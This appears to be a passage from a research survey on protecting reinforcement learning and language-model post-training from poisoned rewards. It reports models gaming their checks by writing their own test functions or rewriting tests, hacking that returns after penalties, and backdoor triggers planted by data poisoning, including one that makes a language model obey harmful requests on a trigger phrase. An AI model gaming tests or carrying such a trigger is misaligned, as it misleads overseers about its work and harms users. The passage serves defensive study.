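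Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's score under the true rewards is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards. In a navigation task with nine states, the attacker's policy scored −0.26 and the best policy scored 0.45. The defended policy scored well above the attacker's whenever the defender's guess at the margin was at least as large as the true margin.

The method gives no protection if the guess is too small, and a guess that is too large can lower performance even when nobody has attacked. If the true values of A and B were 0.45 and 0.55, for example, hedging would earn 0.5 instead of 0.55. Random noise also blurs the exact gaps that the method relies on. The tests used only small tables of states, and Banihashem and colleagues leave the use of the defender's existing knowledge about the true rewards to future work. A developer who first trained the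 policy on correct rewards would have a lot of that knowledge.

The defender does not have to rely on one guess. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat the problem as a game of T rounds:

1. The attacker sees the true rewards, chooses a margin and poisons the rewards.
2. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards, guesses the margin and computes a policy.
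3. The defender learns how well that policy scored under the true rewards, and makes successful guesses more likely in later rounds.

The defender's total loss beyond that of the best single guess in hindsight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average excess loss per round falls to about a tenth. If the true rewards vary randomly around fixed averages, and the defender sees those rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round, the excess loss can grow more slowly.

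The method works only if the defender knows the form of the attack and receives honest feedback. Nika and colleagues prove that a defender who ignores the poisoned rewards, or does not know which form of attack to expect, can keep losing a constant amount per round. Even the best guess may leave the policy short of the optimum. The method suits an operator who gets reliable results late, such as a shop that sees clicks at once and verified sales a month later.

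### Fine-tuning: limiting how far the model moves

During fine-tuning, an attacker can target the verifier's code, its answer key or the data used to train a reward model. Developers start with a capable model, so they can try to keep the new version close to it.

Limiting the size of each update only slows the damage. If each round of training can lower the probability of a good answer by at most a fifth, ten rounds can still take it from 90% to about 10%. The limit gives developers time to notice an attack, but it also slows learning from correct rewards. A KL penalty can limit the total change, because it measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. However, a penalty strong enough to block an attack also blocks much of the improvement, as the GPT-2 example showed. The penalty also preserves any fault in the reference model. If developers keep replacing the reference with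 the latest version, small changes can still add up.

Developers can also remove some opportunities for reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for correct answers and for certain behaviours. At step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The proposed fix is to award the behaviour points only when the answer is correct, which works as long as the correctness check is reliable. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier training problems reduced reward hacking in a coding task. The hacking rate was nearly the same after 800 steps as after 400, so the easier problems did more than delay it.

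### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, they can adjust its rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this formula:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Here ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and the denominator is Youden's index J. If ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer earns 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. On average, the correction restores the true rewards.

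Individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks, and the formula fails when J is zero. For example, if ρ₀ is 0.4 and ρ₁ is 0.5, J is only 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group would exactly cancel the correction, which subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after the step where GRPO normally rescales rewards.

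They also propose a version that needs only ρ₁. It weights accepted answers by ρ₁ and rejected ones by ρ₁ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training still moves in the right direction on average. A small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate ρ₁. If a checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the second model overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections, there are probably about 60 false rejections among the 400. That makes ρ₁ about 60/660, or 9%.

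In tests on small models with simulated and real verifier errors, both versions beat uncorrected training, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, but an attacker's errors need not follow that pattern. A verifier that accepts every answer containing "python" might begin with a false-acceptance rate ρ₀ of 0.05 and a false-rejection rate ρ₁ of 0. The corrected reward for an accepted answer is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so answers containing the keyword get the same reward as before. Error rates measured before a late attack would be out of date once it began. Rechecking rejected answers would reveal a rise in false rejections, but not in false acceptances.

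### Checking a sample with a stronger verifier

Audits check directly for answers that a verifier wrongly accepted. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models with a cheap verifier and send some of the answers it accepts to a stronger one. They call an answer a hack if it passes the first verifier but fails the second.

The reward for a hack that the audit catches makes a large difference. In one of their tasks, the cheap verifier gives 1.2 to an answer it accepts and 0.2 to a properly formatted answer it rejects. Suppose that a group of eight answers contains four hacks and four ordinary failures. The average reward is 0.7, so each hack is 0.5 above average and training makes it more likely. If the audit lowers the hacks' reward to 0.2, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Li and colleagues instead use this rule:

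reward for a caught hack = 2 × reward for a rejected answer − reward for an accepted answer

In the example this is 2 × 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.8. The audit lowers the group's average to −0.3 and exactly reverses the push towards hacking, since each hack is now 0.5 below average and each failure is 0.5 above it.

Which answers are audited matters just as much. A hack gets the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, its advantage is about 2.6 if two answers pass and 0.56 if 12 do. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest accepted answers first.

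The experiment used programming problems where the model could cheat by writing its own test function. At the start, about 24% of answers were hacks. The table shows the share of hacks over the last 10 of 40 training steps. Each audit method had three runs, all with the same penalty for caught hacks and an audit budget of about a third of accepted answers.

| Answers audited | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|
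| None | 53% |
| Random individual answers | 46% to 56% |
| Random whole groups | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted answers | 0% to 0.2% |

The last method also needed about half as many checks as the random methods, because the number of accepted answers fell as hacking disappeared. But with a budget of 10%, it failed in both runs, leaving 40% and 45% of answers as hacks.

All of this depends on a reliable strong verifier, and an attacker who can corrupt both verifiers defeats the audit. Even without an attacker, a model can learn hacks that the verifier misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when researchers penalised only the hacks they could detect, the models ended up with a high rate of undetectable hacks.

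### Learning after release: when to stop updating

After release, users supply many of the rewards, and a false reward may affect other users within hours. The most reliable protection is to stop updating the policy. This also stops it from adapting, so a recommendation system would miss new products and a robot would not adjust to wear in its joints. Freezing the policy also does not undo existing damage or protect a model that takes past rewards as input.

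As a compromise, developers can hold back new feedback, screen it, and release each update only after testing. They can also stop updates automatically when something looks wrong. This check should cover the learner's value estimates as well as its score, because the estimates can fall first, as they did in the two-action task.

A policy can also pass every performance test and still be dangerous. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) altered rewards during training so that simulated walking robots would fall over when a trigger signal appeared in their sensor readings. The table gives average scores over five repetitions.

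| Robot | Situation | Clean agent | Poisoned agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Normal use | 3,486 | 3,410 | 2.18% |
| Hopper | Trigger present | 3,449 | 610 | 82.31% |
| Walker2D | Normal use | 3,541 | 3,378 | 4.59% |
| Walker2D | Trigger present | 3,350 | 962 | 71.27% |

The researchers chose triggers that a normal policy rarely encounters, so ordinary tests are unlikely to include them. If a trigger appears in one episode in 1,000, a test of 100 episodes has about a 10% chance of containing it. Even over a million episodes, an 82% drop in score in one episode per 1,000 would lower the average by less than 0.1%.

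These are among the attack's most favourable results. At the other attack strengths, the poisoned robots lost 6% to 23% of their normal score in Hopper and 4% to 26% in Walker2D. Comparing them with a clean agent would reveal the larger losses. The attacks ran throughout training, so the results do not show whether someone could add a trigger to a policy that is already good. The researchers tested no defence, but they suggest checking whether a policy behaves consistently. For a trained policy, developers could compare its actions before and after each update, including in rare states.

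Common faults, as well as rare ones, can go undetected when only accuracy is measured. In the programming experiment by Li and colleagues, about half of the model's answers to new problems were still hacks despite random audits. There was no detectable difference in accuracy on those problems between this model and the one with almost no hacks. The model tried to cheat on nearly every problem, but its own test function changed the verdict only when its solution was wrong.

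### Poison spread over several stages

Checking each stage of training separately can also give false reassurance. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two stages of language-model training to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Only the second stage involves false rewards in a broad sense, since the first uses false examples.

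In one experiment, the second stage used DPO, without a reward model. The table shows how often the attack worked on a small Qwen model.

| Poisoned examples in stage 1 | Poisoned preferences in stage 2 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

In the first row, training on clean preferences deactivated the poison without removing it, so the model looked repaired, but a few false preferences could bring the poison back. The percentages make the attacker's effort look more evenly split between the stages than it was, because those for the first stage count only the 4,500 examples in which the model should refuse a request. Half a per cent of these is about 23 examples.

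The effect was stronger when the second stage trained a reward model on the preferences and then used PPO to train the language model on its rewards. False preferences alone had almost no effect, even when they made up 5% of the total. Adding poisoned examples in the first stage made the attack succeed on the larger models, though not on the smallest. Poisoning a language model's earlier training can therefore make it easier to corrupt with false rewards.

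Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO training between the poisoned examples and the poisoned reward model largely suppressed the first attack, and the false rewards could not restore it. However, poison introduced during the DPO stage survived PPO. Developers therefore need to test the whole sequence of stages, including how the model responds to a small amount of further poisoning.

### Restoring a saved checkpoint

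Once developers discover an attack, they can restore a copy of the policy saved before the attack (a checkpoint) or continue training the damaged policy on correct rewards. No study appears to have compared these two repairs on the same trained policy after a reward attack.

Restoring a checkpoint is fast, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed. A clean checkpoint removes all the damage to the parameters, but the policy also loses everything it has learned since then, including what it learned from correct rewards. Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an attack begins at step 10,400, and they notice it at step 12,000. They have to return to step 10,000 and lose 2,000 steps. If they don't know when the attack began, they may have to go back much further.

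A corrupted checkpoint can still score well on tests. Policies trained on the poisoned recordings described earlier performed well until online training began, and a policy with a hidden trigger could pass the same tests. Developers also have to restore or check everything else that shapes later training, including the reward model, the reference model for the KL penalty and the stored experience. They must also stop the attack, or it will damage the restored policy too.

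### Retraining on correct rewards

Retraining keeps the policy's recent learning and does not require a clean checkpoint, but correct rewards may not undo the damage. The best evidence comes from another test by Li and colleagues on the same programming problems. They again started with a model that cheated in about 24% of its answers, but this time the strong verifier checked every accepted answer. In one version, each caught hack earned the same reward as any other wrong answer, and after 40 steps the three runs still had hack rates of 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36%. When caught hacks earned the lower, reversed reward, all three runs ended with no hacks.

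This is partly because correct rewards do not always discourage the bad habit. As in the group of eight answers, hacks and ordinary failures earn equal rewards, so a group with no correct answers does not change the model. A correct solution that also contains a fake test function still earns full reward, which reinforces the habit. The model had learned to cheat through an accidental flaw, not an attack. Also, 40 steps is a short time, so longer training might have removed the remaining hacks.

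A short experiment can also mislead in the other direction, because cheating can return after it seems to have stopped. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models tried to rewrite the tests for their own code, mostly failed, and went back to solving the problems. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again and succeeded. Li and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they used a very heavy penalty and a small audit budget. Hacks fell to 2% after about 20 steps, rose to 10% by step 40, and reached 45% within ten steps of further training.

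Agents that store past experience can also keep learning from false rewards after an attack ends. Suppose a deep Q-network keeps its latest 100,000 steps and an attacker has corrupted the most recent 20,000. Even if every new reward is correct, a fifth of the stored rewards remain false for the next 80,000 steps, and the last false one leaves the store only after 100,000. If the states and actions are intact, developers can recalculate the rewards. Otherwise, they can delete the affected records. If the attack lasted long enough to fill the store, deletion leaves it empty, and some of the agents described earlier never recovered after losing their old data.

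Too little exploration can slow recovery even more. Suppose a long attack on the Q-learning agent in the two-action task has lowered A's value to almost −1, while B's is still 0. Seven true rewards for A are enough to raise its value above B's again. But the agent now prefers B, and with an exploration rate of 0.1 it tries A only about once in 20 steps, so recovery takes about 140 steps. With an exploration rate of 0.02 it takes about 700, and an agent that never explores does not recover. The attack needed only about eight steps to reverse the preference, because the agent was choosing A almost every time. Raising the exploration rate speeds up recovery but causes more mistakes, which may be unacceptable for a system in use.

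Recovery can be very fast when the agent has a reliable source of information outside its own experience. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker altered the training environment rather than the rewards. The agents pooled their knowledge to build a model of how the real environment works, then each retrained its damaged policy on imagined episodes from that model. In a simulated grid world, the policies performed well again after only two episodes of real interaction. Repairing damage from false rewards this way would also require a trustworthy source of rewards for the imagined episodes.

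If no checkpoint is clean, developers can correct the reward function and train a new policy from scratch. This option requires the most training, and its success depends on how well they corrected the rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether repaired reward functions would also work for new policies with different random starting points. They generally did, and in a simulated pandemic longer training improved the result. But the length of training could affect whether a repaired reward function remained valid, so the study recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.
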